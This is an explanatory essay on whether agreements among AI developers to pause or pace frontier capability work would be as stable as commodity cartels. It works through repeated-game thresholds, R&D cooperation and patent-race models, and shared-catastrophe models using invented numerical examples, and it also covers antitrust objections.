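# How Agreements to Restrain AI Capability Differ from Commodity Cartels, and What That Does to Their Stability

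## What a cartel restricts and what an AI slowdown would restrict

A cartel is an agreement among competing sellers to limit output or fix prices so that they all earn more. The best-known cartels deal in commodities. OPEC, for example, is a group of oil-exporting countries that sets production targets for its members. Economists have long asked why some cartels last for years while others collapse within months.

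In 2026 the same question came up about artificial intelligence. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The heads of several frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI models of their time, later publicly supported a slowdown. Some supporters want a pause, which would stop specified capability work for a time. Others want pacing, which would continue that work at a deliberately limited speed so that safety work can keep up. Critics replied that rivals who agree to hold back together are forming a cartel. If they are right, cartel theory should help predict whether such an agreement would last.

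### Why a cartel pays, and why its members cheat

A cartel usually gives each member a quota, the most it may sell in a given period. In an invented example, two sellers share a market in which the price equals 24 minus the total number of units they sell, and units cost nothing to make. When they compete, each sells 8 units, the price is 8 and each earns 64. If both accept a quota of 6, the price rises to 12 and each earns 72. Each extra unit lowers the price of both sellers' units, but the seller who adds it considers only the loss on its own sales, so competing sellers produce more than is good for them as a group.

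By the same arithmetic, each seller has an incentive to exceed the quota. If one stays at 6 units, the other earns the most by selling 9. The price then falls to 9, so the cheat earns 81 and the honest seller earns 54.

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler accepted that an industry's sellers earn the most in total when they act together as a monopolist would. He argued that the difficulty is policing the deal, since a member who secretly cuts its price is hard to catch.

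If the sellers met only once, each would cheat. The prospect of future profit can hold them to the deal, and economists have a standard test for whether it is enough. Let C be a member's yearly profit while everyone keeps the deal, D its profit in a year when it alone cheats, and P its yearly profit after the deal has collapsed and competition has returned. Assume that the others discover the cheating within the year and never cooperate again. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one unit of profit received next year, and lies between 0 and 1. Patience raises δ, but even a patient seller has a low δ if it doubts that the market will exist next year.

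Keeping the deal forever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which sums to C/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth D this year and P in every later year, or D + δP/(1 − δ). The deal holds if the value of keeping it is at least as large:

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ turns this into a threshold:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

The numerator is the one-year gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus the yearly loss that follows, C − P.

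In another invented example, a member earns C = 10 a year while the deal holds, D = 15 in the year it cheats, and P = 6 a year under the competition that follows. Keeping the deal is worthwhile only if the member's discount factor is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 10/0.1 = 100 and cheating is worth 15 + 54 = 69, so the member keeps it. At 0.5, keeping the deal is worth 20 and cheating is worth 21, so the member cheats. A larger gain from cheating or a milder punishment makes the deal harder to keep. Raising D to 30 raises the threshold to 5/6, as does leaving D at 15 and raising P to 9.

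An agreement that passes the test is self-enforcing, meaning that the parties keep it without an outside enforcer because any party that broke it would lose more than it gained. Passing does not guarantee cooperation. Everyone keeping the agreement is then one equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone), but permanent competition is another, since a seller who expects everyone else to cheat has no reason to hold back.

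### What AI developers would stop doing

AI developers don't produce a countable commodity like barrels of oil. The restraints under discussion apply to three activities: training runs (the large computations that produce a new model), the use of new models to build their successors, and release to customers.

Proposals to pause AI capability work differ in scope. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, describes a narrow pause that stops all frontier training runs and a wide one that also stops small-scale research aimed at capability. Concern about models that build models comes partly from the developer Anthropic, which warned in 2026 of a system able to design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according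 to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026).

A limit on release is the restraint most like a quota, because it keeps a finished product from buyers. A limit on training does not affect current sales, since the developer can still sell as much use of its existing models as customers want. A limit on using a new model for in-house research may not affect anything the company sells, since the model may be one it has not released. Under the last two limits, customers lose future quality rather than present quantity. Subscribers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 make roughly this complaint. They say that a joint slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

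A shared pause also needs a shared definition of what is being paused, whereas oil producers can at least all measure output in barrels. Irving points out that a company pausing alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on one definition for every company.

### Coordinated pausing, an early design

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published a detailed scheme in 2023, well before the calls of 2026. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that one developer's discovery of a dangerous capability should halt similar work everywhere. Their scheme has five steps:

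1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer of the failed model contains it, investigates why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
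5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which might sit higher than the danger threshold that set off the pause.

Besides halting training, developers would restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and would stop publishing related research, so that outsiders could not quickly build the same thing. Restricting access is the part most like a production cut, because buyers lose something they already had. Developers cannot restrict access to a model once anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so Alaga and Schuett would have participants keep frontier weights private.

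A cartel member under a quota has to resist the temptation to overproduce all year, whereas developers under this scheme only have to test their models until one fails. They then bear a large burden all at once, because they have to pause. Alaga and Schuett estimated that a pause could cost developers millions or even billions of dollars in revenue and weaken their position in the market.

They described four versions, which differ mainly in who checks compliance and what a breach costs.

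| Version | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Damage to reputation | Each developer alone |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests several developers' models | Damages under the audit contract | The auditor |
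| Legal requirement | A regulator | Administrative fines | The regulator |

The contractual penalty is easy to add to the repeated-game test. If a cheat pays a fine F in the year of the breach, D becomes D − F. In the base example, a fine of 2 lowers the threshold from 5/9 to 3/7, and a fine of 5 removes the gain from cheating. Alaga and Schuett note that courts in many jurisdictions will not force a party to do what it promised, so a developer could breach the agreement and pay the fine. They suggest tying penalties to revenue to make that too expensive. But a fine that deters a company in an ordinary year may not deter one that expects a breakthrough.

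A fine also requires a valid contract. Members of an illegal cartel cannot sue one another for exceeding a quota, and developers who sign a pausing agreement may be in the same position. Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, ranks ways of pausing by their exposure to US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement. Purely voluntary pausing raises little concern, a mutual auditor raises more, and a formal agreement among developers raises the most. Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection (breaking an agreement, openly or secretly, while others keep to it) would make a pause work, but they would also prove to a court that competitors had made a deal. A legal requirement to pause largely avoids the problem, because developers who obey a statute are not conspiring by doing so.

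Alaga and Schuett did not say how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as "similar". They also expected some developers to trigger pauses dishonestly, perhaps to delay rivals if they were ahead or to catch up if they were behind. Their main remedies were transparent testing and whistleblower protection. They acknowledged that no empirical evidence yet supported the scheme's benefits, and they doubted that developers would sign a binding pausing agreement. They preferred the mutual auditor for the near term and a legal requirement eventually.

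Even the simpler promise "we will pause if you do" may be hard for companies to carry out. Irving argues that a conditional pause is not strictly easier to obtain than an unconditional one, because it commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. The objection also applies to the repeated-game test, which assumes that members will watch one another and retaliate when one defects.

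### Who calls a slowdown a cartel

The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* that AI companies are stuck in a ruinous race because customers can switch chatbots very easily. Each new model takes buyers from the last one and forces every rival to spend again. A "nonaggression pact" would let them all stop spending. Doctorow thinks the talk of superintelligence is hype that serves to win government permission for the pact. Whether or not that is true, developers could gain from joint restraint by spending less, even if prices stayed the same.

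Doctorow also argues that supply from outside the pact would undermine it. By Doctorow's account, Chinese models with downloadable weights were only four months behind the American frontier, so the pact would need a ban on them as well. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported other critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as many competitors were trying to catch up.

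The antitrust writers Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, similarly call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they too want AI safety talks to go ahead under a different structure. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that American competition lawyers fear a collective slowdown would be an unlawful agreement between competitors. Felstead also describes a coordinated pause as an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and says its members have "huge incentives" to defect.

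Felstead also allows that there "may be merit" in treating frontier AI as different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. If the danger is real, these outsiders may be the main people a successful slowdown protects, whereas a successful cartel makes outsiders pay higher prices.

Supporters of a slowdown more often describe a trap than defend a deal. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described a growing consensus that progress might soon demand a slowdown but that no single lab could afford to brake alone. The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. That description does not separate a slowdown from a cartel, since two sellers deciding whether to honour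 their quotas for a single year face the same dilemma. Any difference in stability has to come from the payoffs and from what the parties can observe. Four claims about those are in dispute, and each needs testing:

- Restraint may raise no price, because a developer that stops training can go on selling its existing models on the old terms, and then C may be little or no higher than P.
- The reward for breaking away may go to one winner, because in a winner-take-all contest a lead, once won, yields most of the reward and rivals cannot take it back, which makes D very large and later punishment useless.
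- Capability may be much harder to measure than barrels or tonnes, so that a developer could cheat for a long time and collect D more than once before anyone noticed.
- The stated motive is to avoid disaster, and if a catastrophe would end the profits of every developer, whoever caused it, then a developer that defects also puts its own future income at risk.

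## Models of restraint with no price gain and a prize for the winner

If a slowdown raises no price, developers may earn less under it than under open competition, making C smaller than P. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that both lose profit when both slow down, unless a disaster threatens them.

### When both firms profit from progress

In their model a firm's profit at any moment is

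exp(αA − βB)

where A is the firm's own capability, B is its rival's, and exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The parameter α sets how fast a firm's profit rises with its own capability, and β sets how fast it falls with its rival's. Both are positive and α is the larger. Development itself costs nothing.

Take α = 2 and β = 1, and start both firms at zero capability, where each earns 1. A spell of development adds 0.1 to a firm's capability. The firm's profit then depends on both choices:

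| | Rival develops | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Firm develops | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Firm holds back | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Each firm does better by developing, whatever its rival does, just as each player in the prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting. But here both firms would be worse off if they both held back (1.00 each instead of 1.11). Game theorists call this a deadlock, a game in which each player's own interest matches their joint interest.

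The loss from restraint grows with time. If both firms race forever and no disaster happens, each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β. With future profits discounted at a rate r, each firm's profits are worth 1/(r − (α − β)) in total, which is 0.5 when r = 3 and α − β = 1. If both firms go at half speed, the total is 0.4, and if both pause forever, it is 0.33.

Raising P from 6 to 12 turns the base example into a deal of this sort. At a discount factor of 0.9, racing is worth 12/0.1 = 120 to each firm, while restraint is still worth 100. Cheating first and racing afterwards is worth 15 + 108 = 123. The threshold becomes (15 − 10)/(15 − 12) = 5/3, and since a discount factor cannot exceed 1, no amount of patience saves the deal. The threat that holds a cartel together is a return to competition, and here that threat is an offer of higher profit. (The deal is already lost at P = 10, where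 the threshold is exactly 1.)

A lot therefore depends on α being larger than β, which means that better models must enlarge the market by more than they move customers from one firm to the other. Fudenberg and Koh chose the formula to keep the mathematics simple and did not fit it to any company's revenue. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), offers a different formula, in which each firm earns a share of a prize. The firm's share depends on how its technology compares with its rival's, and the size of the prize depends on how fast technology makes the market grow. If the prize doesn't grow, two firms that advance in step each keep half of the same amount. Restraint and racing then bring in equal revenue, and whichever costs less is more profitable.

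### What developers might save by slowing down

The assumption of free development leaves out the cost of racing. Suppose racing earns each developer 12 a year before research and computing costs, and costs 4 a year more than restraint. P is then 8. If the 15 a cheat earns is already net of its own extra spending, the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71, and a patient firm keeps the deal. In this example, no deal is possible unless restraint saves more than 2 a year.

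A longer selling life for each model has the same effect. Say a model costs 12 to build and brings in 20 a year. It nets 8 a year if a better model displaces it after one year, and 14 a year if it sells for two. This is the mechanism in Doctorow's complaint about a ruinous race. The gain depends on customers continuing to pay 20 a year for an ageing model, and they may not if a supplier outside the agreement offers something newer.

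Economists have a well-developed theory of firms that agree about research while still competing for customers. The standard model is in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). Two firms first choose how much research to do to lower their production costs, and then choose how much to sell. A share s of each firm's research, between 0 and 1, leaks to the other.

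A rival's research hurts a firm by lowering the rival's production costs, but it also helps the firm because some of the research leaks. In the model the two effects cancel when s is one half. When s is lower, each firm's research harms the other, so firms that decide together do less of it than rivals would; when s is higher, the research helps the other firm, and they do more. Firms never earn less by cooperating on research, since they could always choose the amounts they would have chosen as rivals.

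An example with invented numbers shows where the gain comes from. The price is 11 minus total sales, and a unit costs 4 to make before any research. Doing x units of research costs x² and cuts the cost of making each unit by x, and no research leaks between firms. The last column applies the repeated-game test, assuming that the firms play the same game every year and that research lowers costs only in the year they do it.

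| Agreement | Research by each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5.00 | 5.00 | – |
| Cut research to the most profitable joint level | 0.875 | 5.75 | 6.13 | 0.55 |
| Do no research | 0 | 6.33 | 5.44 | 0.91 |

The price does rise when the firms cut research, but only because their costs stay high. Each firm's profit before research spending falls from 9 to 6.89, so restraint hurts them on that measure, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The firms still gain overall because their research spending falls by more, from 4 to 0.77.

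The cartel that only cuts research is about as stable as the price cartel in the base example (0.55 against 0.56). A complete halt is far less stable, because each firm earns less by keeping to it and more by cheating. A firm that breaks a complete halt makes 9.80 that year, compared with 7.50 for breaking a partial cut, because its rival has done no research at all. If AI developers are like these firms, an agreement to slow research would hold in some cases where an agreement to pause it would not.

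Amir, Garcia and colleagues (2011), in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels*, studied a complete halt to research in the same model. They found that two rivals can both be better off doing no research, but only when little of it would leak between them, and never when s is above 20%. Neither firm would stop alone, because the first bit of research costs almost nothing and always raises its own profit. This prisoner's dilemma is less common when research is expensive, since firms then do less of it anyway. They concluded that a pact to do no research always harms consumers, and that ordinary law against collusion would probably forbid it.

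### Leakage, similar products and softer competition

Whether a profit-seeking research pact would slow AI down depends on how much of each firm's research leaks to the others. If s is 0.8 in the invented market, rivals do 1.23 units of research each and cooperating firms do 2.19. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, restate an earlier result about industries in which all the firms share their research fully and also choose their spending jointly. Their profits are higher and their prices lower than if they only shared, only chose jointly, or did neither. So the most profitable research cartel in that setting shares its knowledge and does research faster.

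D’Aspremont and Jacquemin’s (1990) correction to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* lists what makes s high. General research leaks more than work on a specific application, standardised products carry more of the research in them, and members of a cooperative agreement learn more from one another than outsiders do. AI developers score fairly high on the first two, and rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a leading one. That points towards a pact to pool research. A pause might lower s, however, because developers under Alaga and Schuett’s scheme would stop publishing research related to the dangerous model. The less research leaks, the more profitable a joint cut in research becomes.

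Whether firms gain from stopping research together also depends on how similar their products are. *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation*, by Buccella, Fanti and Gori, models two firms whose products customers may see as different. With identical products and no leakage, research is a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms would gain from stopping together. Once the products differ enough, the game becomes a deadlock even with no leakage, in which both firms earn more when both do research than when neither does, and customers benefit too. If customers switch chatbots very easily, as Doctorow claims, the AI market resembles the first case. If instead each developer has customers who prefer its product, the market resembles the second, and a joint slowdown would cost the developers money.

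The last possible gain is softer price competition. Developers who meet to discuss a slowdown might find it easier to agree on prices too, and members of a joint programme could punish anyone who cheats by withdrawing its benefits. Sovinsky found evidence consistent with firms using joint research ventures to collude. After a change in antitrust policy, the probability of joining such a venture fell on average by 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% among telecommunications firms and 33% among petroleum refiners. The comparison is loose, though, because those firms did research together and a pause would stop research.

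Softer competition might even undermine a slowdown. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that collude on both research and sales do more research than firms that collude on research alone, because they keep more of the value it creates. With the invented numbers and no leakage, each firm does 1 unit of research instead of 0.875. A freeze on capability might make price competition tougher, if it stopped developers from setting their models apart.

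None of these models uses data from AI companies, so their assumption that restraint raises no price is still a guess. It is a good guess if progress brings in many new customers and costs little relative to what those customers pay, but a poor one if developers spend heavily to take the same customers from each other. In that case, a slowdown has payoffs close to a cartel's, which makes it easier to keep but also strengthens the antitrust critics' argument.

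### Races for a single prize

Economists have long used models of patent races to study contests in which the first firm to finish takes the reward. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the early models, such as Glenn Loury's (1979), had each firm choose once how much to invest. Later models by Fudenberg and others (1983) and by Harris and Vickers (1985) let firms watch each other's progress and respond to it.

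Even a simple race gives firms a reason to slow down together. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 120, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total effort. Full effort costs 36 and half effort costs 18. If both make full effort, each has an even chance of winning and expects 60 − 36 = 24. If both make half effort, their chances are the same and each expects 60 − 18 = 42. A firm that makes full effort against a rival's half effort has a two-thirds chance of winning and expects 80 − 36 = 44, while its rival expects 40 − 18 = 22.

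This is a mild prisoner's dilemma, and the size of the prize weakens a deal much less than the lack of later prizes does. If the firms competed for a new prize of 120 every year, the threshold would be (44 − 42)/(44 − 24) = 0.1, so even very impatient firms would keep a deal. If there is only one prize, the firms can't punish cheating in a later year, so both make full effort.

Rivalry for a single prize also makes firms move too early. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates a model by Tan in which developers choose when to launch. Launching costs I, the prize is worth V, and the follower receives a share S of it. If we leave out the possibility of disaster, a firm launches as soon as leading is worth as much as following, which happens when (1 − S)V − I = SV, or V = I/(1 − 2S). Firms therefore launch earlier when the follower's share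 is smaller. They wait until the prize is worth five times the cost if the follower gets 40% of it, and twice the cost if the follower gets 25%. If the follower gets nothing, they launch as soon as the prize covers the cost.

Between a prize every year and a single final prize lies a lead that lasts for some time. Kultti, Takalo and Toikka (2004), in *Patents Hinder Collusion*, worked out what such a lead does to a price cartel. Two firms have made the same invention and share the monopoly profit from it. Without patents, a firm that undercuts its partner takes the whole profit for one period and then earns nothing, so the deal holds if the discount factor is at least one half. With patents, the cheat's best move is to patent the invention. It then takes the whole profit for as long as the patent lasts, and its former partner cannot retaliate. For a patent of T periods, the deal holds only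 if

δ^T ≥ 1/2

At a discount factor of 0.9, this allows a patent of six periods but not seven. A patent of twenty periods requires a discount factor of about 0.97, and if the patent never expired, no discount factor below 1 would be high enough. An AI developer's lead is not a legal right, but if rivals cannot close it for T years, it protects a cheater from punishment in the same way.

### A small chance of a permanent lead

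A developer that breaks a pause cannot be sure of winning such a lead, so the chance matters as well as the length. Go back to the original cartel payoffs, with C = 10, D = 15 and P = 6, and a discount factor of 0.9. Keeping the deal is worth 100 and cheating is worth 69. Now let cheating also bring a chance q of a lead that no rival can ever close, worth 500 from next year on (50 a year forever, say). The cheat earns 15 this year. From next year it has either the lead, worth 500, or a place in an ordinary competitive market, worth 60. Cheating is therefore worth

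15 + 0.9 × [500q + 60(1 − q)] = 69 + 396q

This exceeds 100 when q exceeds 31/396, or about 8%. A cartel with a comfortable margin of safety therefore breaks down once each member thinks its chance of breaking away for good is higher than that.

Patience, the usual remedy, barely helps. With the lead still paying 50 a year, the breaking point rises to only one in eleven, about 9%, as the discount factor approaches 1. This is because a firm that cares more about the future puts a higher value on both the deal and a permanent lead.

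The example makes the deal look too attractive by assuming that if the deal collapses and nobody has broken away, the firms go back to competing and nobody ever wins the lead. If renewed racing gave each firm an even chance of a lead worth 500, racing would be worth about 250 before costs, against 100 for restraint. Two firms that believed this and feared no disaster would have no reason to sign, unless the race would cost them most of the prize.

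### Whether anyone can win decisively

All this depends on a lead being both large and lasting, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt in *Against racing to AGI*. They write mainly about states and the prospect of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to allow complete domination of everyone else. They treat AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing tend to assume that some level gives its holder power over anyone one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it more plausible that the leader would have to be many levels ahead, perhaps at level 30 while its rivals were at 15.

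Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a gap that wide may never open. If returns to computing power and data diminish, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it, and followers can also learn from the leader's models. State-backed thieves can probably steal model weights, since AI companies' security is generally far too weak to stop them. And a state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage could sabotage or even bomb its data centres. They concede that none of this is conclusive. An AI system that found more efficient training methods could help build a successor that found still better ones, and a lead might then widen quickly.

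The argument carries over to companies only in part. Companies do not bomb one another's data centres, and a model stolen by a foreign state doesn't necessarily reach the leader's commercial rivals. Companies also need far less than world domination for the reward to be worth cheating for. In the example above, a market position worth five times what the deal pays was enough. But catching up cheaply matters just as much between companies as between states, and the example shows how much. Suppose a successful breakaway earns 50 a year for a limited time, after which competition returns and it earns 6 a year:

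| How long the lead lasts | Chance of winning it at which the deal breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 78% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 5 years | 19% |
| 10 years | 12% |
| Forever | 8% |

If rivals catch up within a year, only a firm that is nearly sure of success breaks the deal. Determining which row AI developers are in requires evidence about how long leads have lasted, which theory can't provide.

Beliefs about whether a lead would be permanent matter as much as the facts, because a firm that wrongly thinks its lead would be permanent will still cheat. In the payoff table that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to advocates of racing, a player scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They cut the 4 to 3 because they doubt that racing alone would bring a decisive advantage, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. They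 separately cut the 2 to 1 because of catastrophic risk. The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because racing still never scores less than holding back. The two choices score the same if the other player holds back, but racing scores more if the other player races, so any doubt about the other side favors racing. They answer that a player who holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

### When trailing firms give up and when they fight harder

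The punishment in the repeated-game test also needs someone to carry it out. If a firm breaks away and its rivals give up, it faces no competition and earns more than P from then on. The share-of-the-prize formula in *Racing to Ruin* shows when this is likely. It has a steepness parameter, which sets how strongly a firm's share responds to a difference in capability. Take a firm that is one unit of capability behind, and ask how much share it would win by gaining 0.1:

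- At a steepness of 0.5 it holds 38% of the prize and would gain 1.2 percentage points.
- At a steepness of 1 it holds 27% and would gain 2.0 points.
- At a steepness of 4 it holds 2% and would gain 0.9 points.

A somewhat steeper contest therefore makes the trailing firm try harder, but a very steep one leaves it no reason to try. Even then, a firm that expects one more breakthrough to put it in front has a reason to continue, so punishment remains possible when firms can leapfrog each other. The profit function exp(αA − βB) leaves out discouragement, because a given step of progress multiplies a firm's profit by the same factor however far behind it is.

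Being behind also changes what the deal is worth to a firm. Suppose a slowdown freezes the developers in their present order. The leader earns 13 a year under it and the trailing firm earns 7, while D stays at 15 and P at 6 for both. The leader keeps the deal at any discount factor above 2/9. The trailing firm needs one above 8/9, because the deal pays it only 1 a year more than competition does. An agreement that let the trailing firm catch up before the limits applied to both would pay it more, but the leader would have to give up the position that made the freeze attractive.

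## Models of restraint when everyone shares the risk of disaster

In the models so far, the worst outcome for a developer is falling behind. Adding a shared risk of disaster lowers the expected payoff from racing, which can sustain agreements that would otherwise fail.

### How a yearly chance of disaster changes the example

The deal that fails however patient the firms are has C = 10, D = 15 and P = 12. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 100 to each firm and racing is worth 120. Suppose that any year in which either firm races has a probability h of ending in a disaster that stops all profits for good. There is no such risk while both firms hold back.

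A racing firm reaches the next year only with probability 1 − h, so it discounts next year's profits by 0.9(1 − h) instead of 0.9. If both firms race until disaster strikes, each expects

12/(1 − 0.9(1 − h))

This falls to 100 when h is about 2.2%. At any higher risk, both firms would rather hold back together than race together. Deterring cheating takes a slightly higher risk, about 2.6%, because a firm that cheats earns 15 in the year of the breach instead of the 12 it would earn from joint racing. At a yearly risk of 2.6%, the chance of disaster within ten years is nearly one in four.

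The prospect of winning the lead makes cheating much harder to deter. Suppose cheating also brings a 10% chance of a lead worth 500. The yearly risk of disaster needed to deter it rises to about 10.5% if the winner is safe once it has won, perhaps because it can stop racing. If the winner has to keep racing at the same risk to stay ahead, about 6.3% is enough. With a 50% chance of a safe lead, the yearly risk would have to reach about 64%. So a shared risk of disaster can sustain an agreement against ordinary competition, but it does much less to deter a firm that expects to win outright and then stop racing.

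### When one firm's restraint does not lower the risk

The arithmetic above depends on the rival holding back too. If the rival will race regardless, holding back doesn't make the disaster any less likely and only costs the firm money.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who compete to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and who share the risk of disaster. Kapelko restates this model but leaves out the disaster. Suppose a launch costs 20 and has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case the winner takes the whole prize, V. Otherwise it causes a disaster, with a loss of 200 for each player. The leader expects 0.8V − 40 − 20 and the follower expects −40. Because both expect the same loss of 40 from disaster, it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following, and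 each player launches as soon as V reaches 25.

At that moment the leader's expected payoff is 20 − 40 − 20 = −40. A player with no rival would have waited until V reached 75. If the disaster causes a loss of 400 instead of 200, that player waits until V reaches 125, but rivals still launch at 25. Tan calls the range between the two values of V the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

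The result depends on which outcomes the players can compare. Each chooses between launching now and watching its rival launch now at the same risk, and the comparison leaves out the possibility that both wait. Tan defends this by arguing that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default. Tan contrasts this model with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race starts and mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two models differ mainly in whether rivals can still respond to each other.

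Tan's remedies change the payoffs instead of relying on promises. If the follower gets 40% of the prize, the players wait until V reaches 125, the point at which a planner who counted both players' losses would also launch. A deposit of 400, which a player forfeits if it launches an unsafe system, has the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover global ruin. Sharing the prize looks more practical, but the players would need a contract that still binds the winner after it has won.

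### A safety threshold that moves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see and respond to what the other does. A firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed). The safety threshold, which is the most capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no disaster risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet) depends on the distance from the threshold and never falls as that distance grows. Two racing firms pull ahead of the threshold at speed 1 − g, while two pacing firms advance with it at speed g and face no danger.

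Since the hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing hazard. Write it as λ. Profits still follow exp(αA − βB), with future profits discounted at a rate r. Relative to a firm's current profit, the two paths are worth:

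- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both firms race
- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace

Pacing is worth more when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both firms give up by slowing together from speed 1 to speed g.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its growth falls by (1 − g)α while its rival keeps advancing, so nothing offsets the loss. Slowing alone is therefore attractive only if it avoids a hazard greater than (1 − g)α. These two cutoffs separate the theorem's three regions. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1. The table uses r = 3, as before.

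| Effective hazard | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on current capability and safety. It applies to two patterns of behaviour, always racing and a particular way of pacing, so "pacing only" means that always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Even then, firms following the pacing strategy keep racing if capability is already far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to danger for too long.

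If firms discount the future at about 10% a year, one unit of time in the example is 30 years, and the cutoffs are hazards of about 1.7% and 3.3% a year. But these cutoffs assume that joint racing raises profits by only about 3.3% a year. If it raised them by 40% a year, with g still 0.5, the lower cutoff would be 20% a year. The model would then also require a discount rate above 40%. The faster AI profits grow with capability, the more dangerous racing has to be before profit-seeking firms prefer to pace.

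Fudenberg and Koh also show that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. When g is 0.9, for instance, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience matters only if the hazard rises during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later years, when the danger is greater.

### The middle region

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing to racing, yet both outcomes are equilibria. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, which uses an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm at the threshold with a small lead can pace while its rival races to catch up, which takes a fifth of a unit of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race as well, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival instead joins it in pacing, the leader's payoff is about 0.370.

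Unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, a firm in the middle region would hold back if it knew that its rival would. The problem is that it may not trust its rival to do so. A public announcement might help, because a firm that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to break its own promise to do the same.

The yearly example shows how much trust is necessary. Suppose that a firm which holds back while its rival races earns 4 that year, and that both race from then on. A firm should hold back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same:

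| Yearly chance of disaster under racing | Chance that the rival holds back must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 76% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 19% |

Here, the greater the danger, the less firms need to trust each other to make a deal. At a 3% risk of disaster a deal is possible, but a firm needs to be fairly sure of its rival before it takes part.

### What the threat of a race adds

The pacing strategy in the theorem contains no deliberate punishment. If one firm gets ahead, the other races until it has caught up, so in many positions the leader does better to wait. Fudenberg and Koh also study a grim trigger, under which both firms pace until one deviates, after which both race forever.

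A grim trigger can provably sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth more than joint racing at every point along the way. The result holds for a much wider range of profit formulas than exp(αA − βB), as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Under that condition, the threat to race is credible because racing is a firm's best reply to a rival that races.

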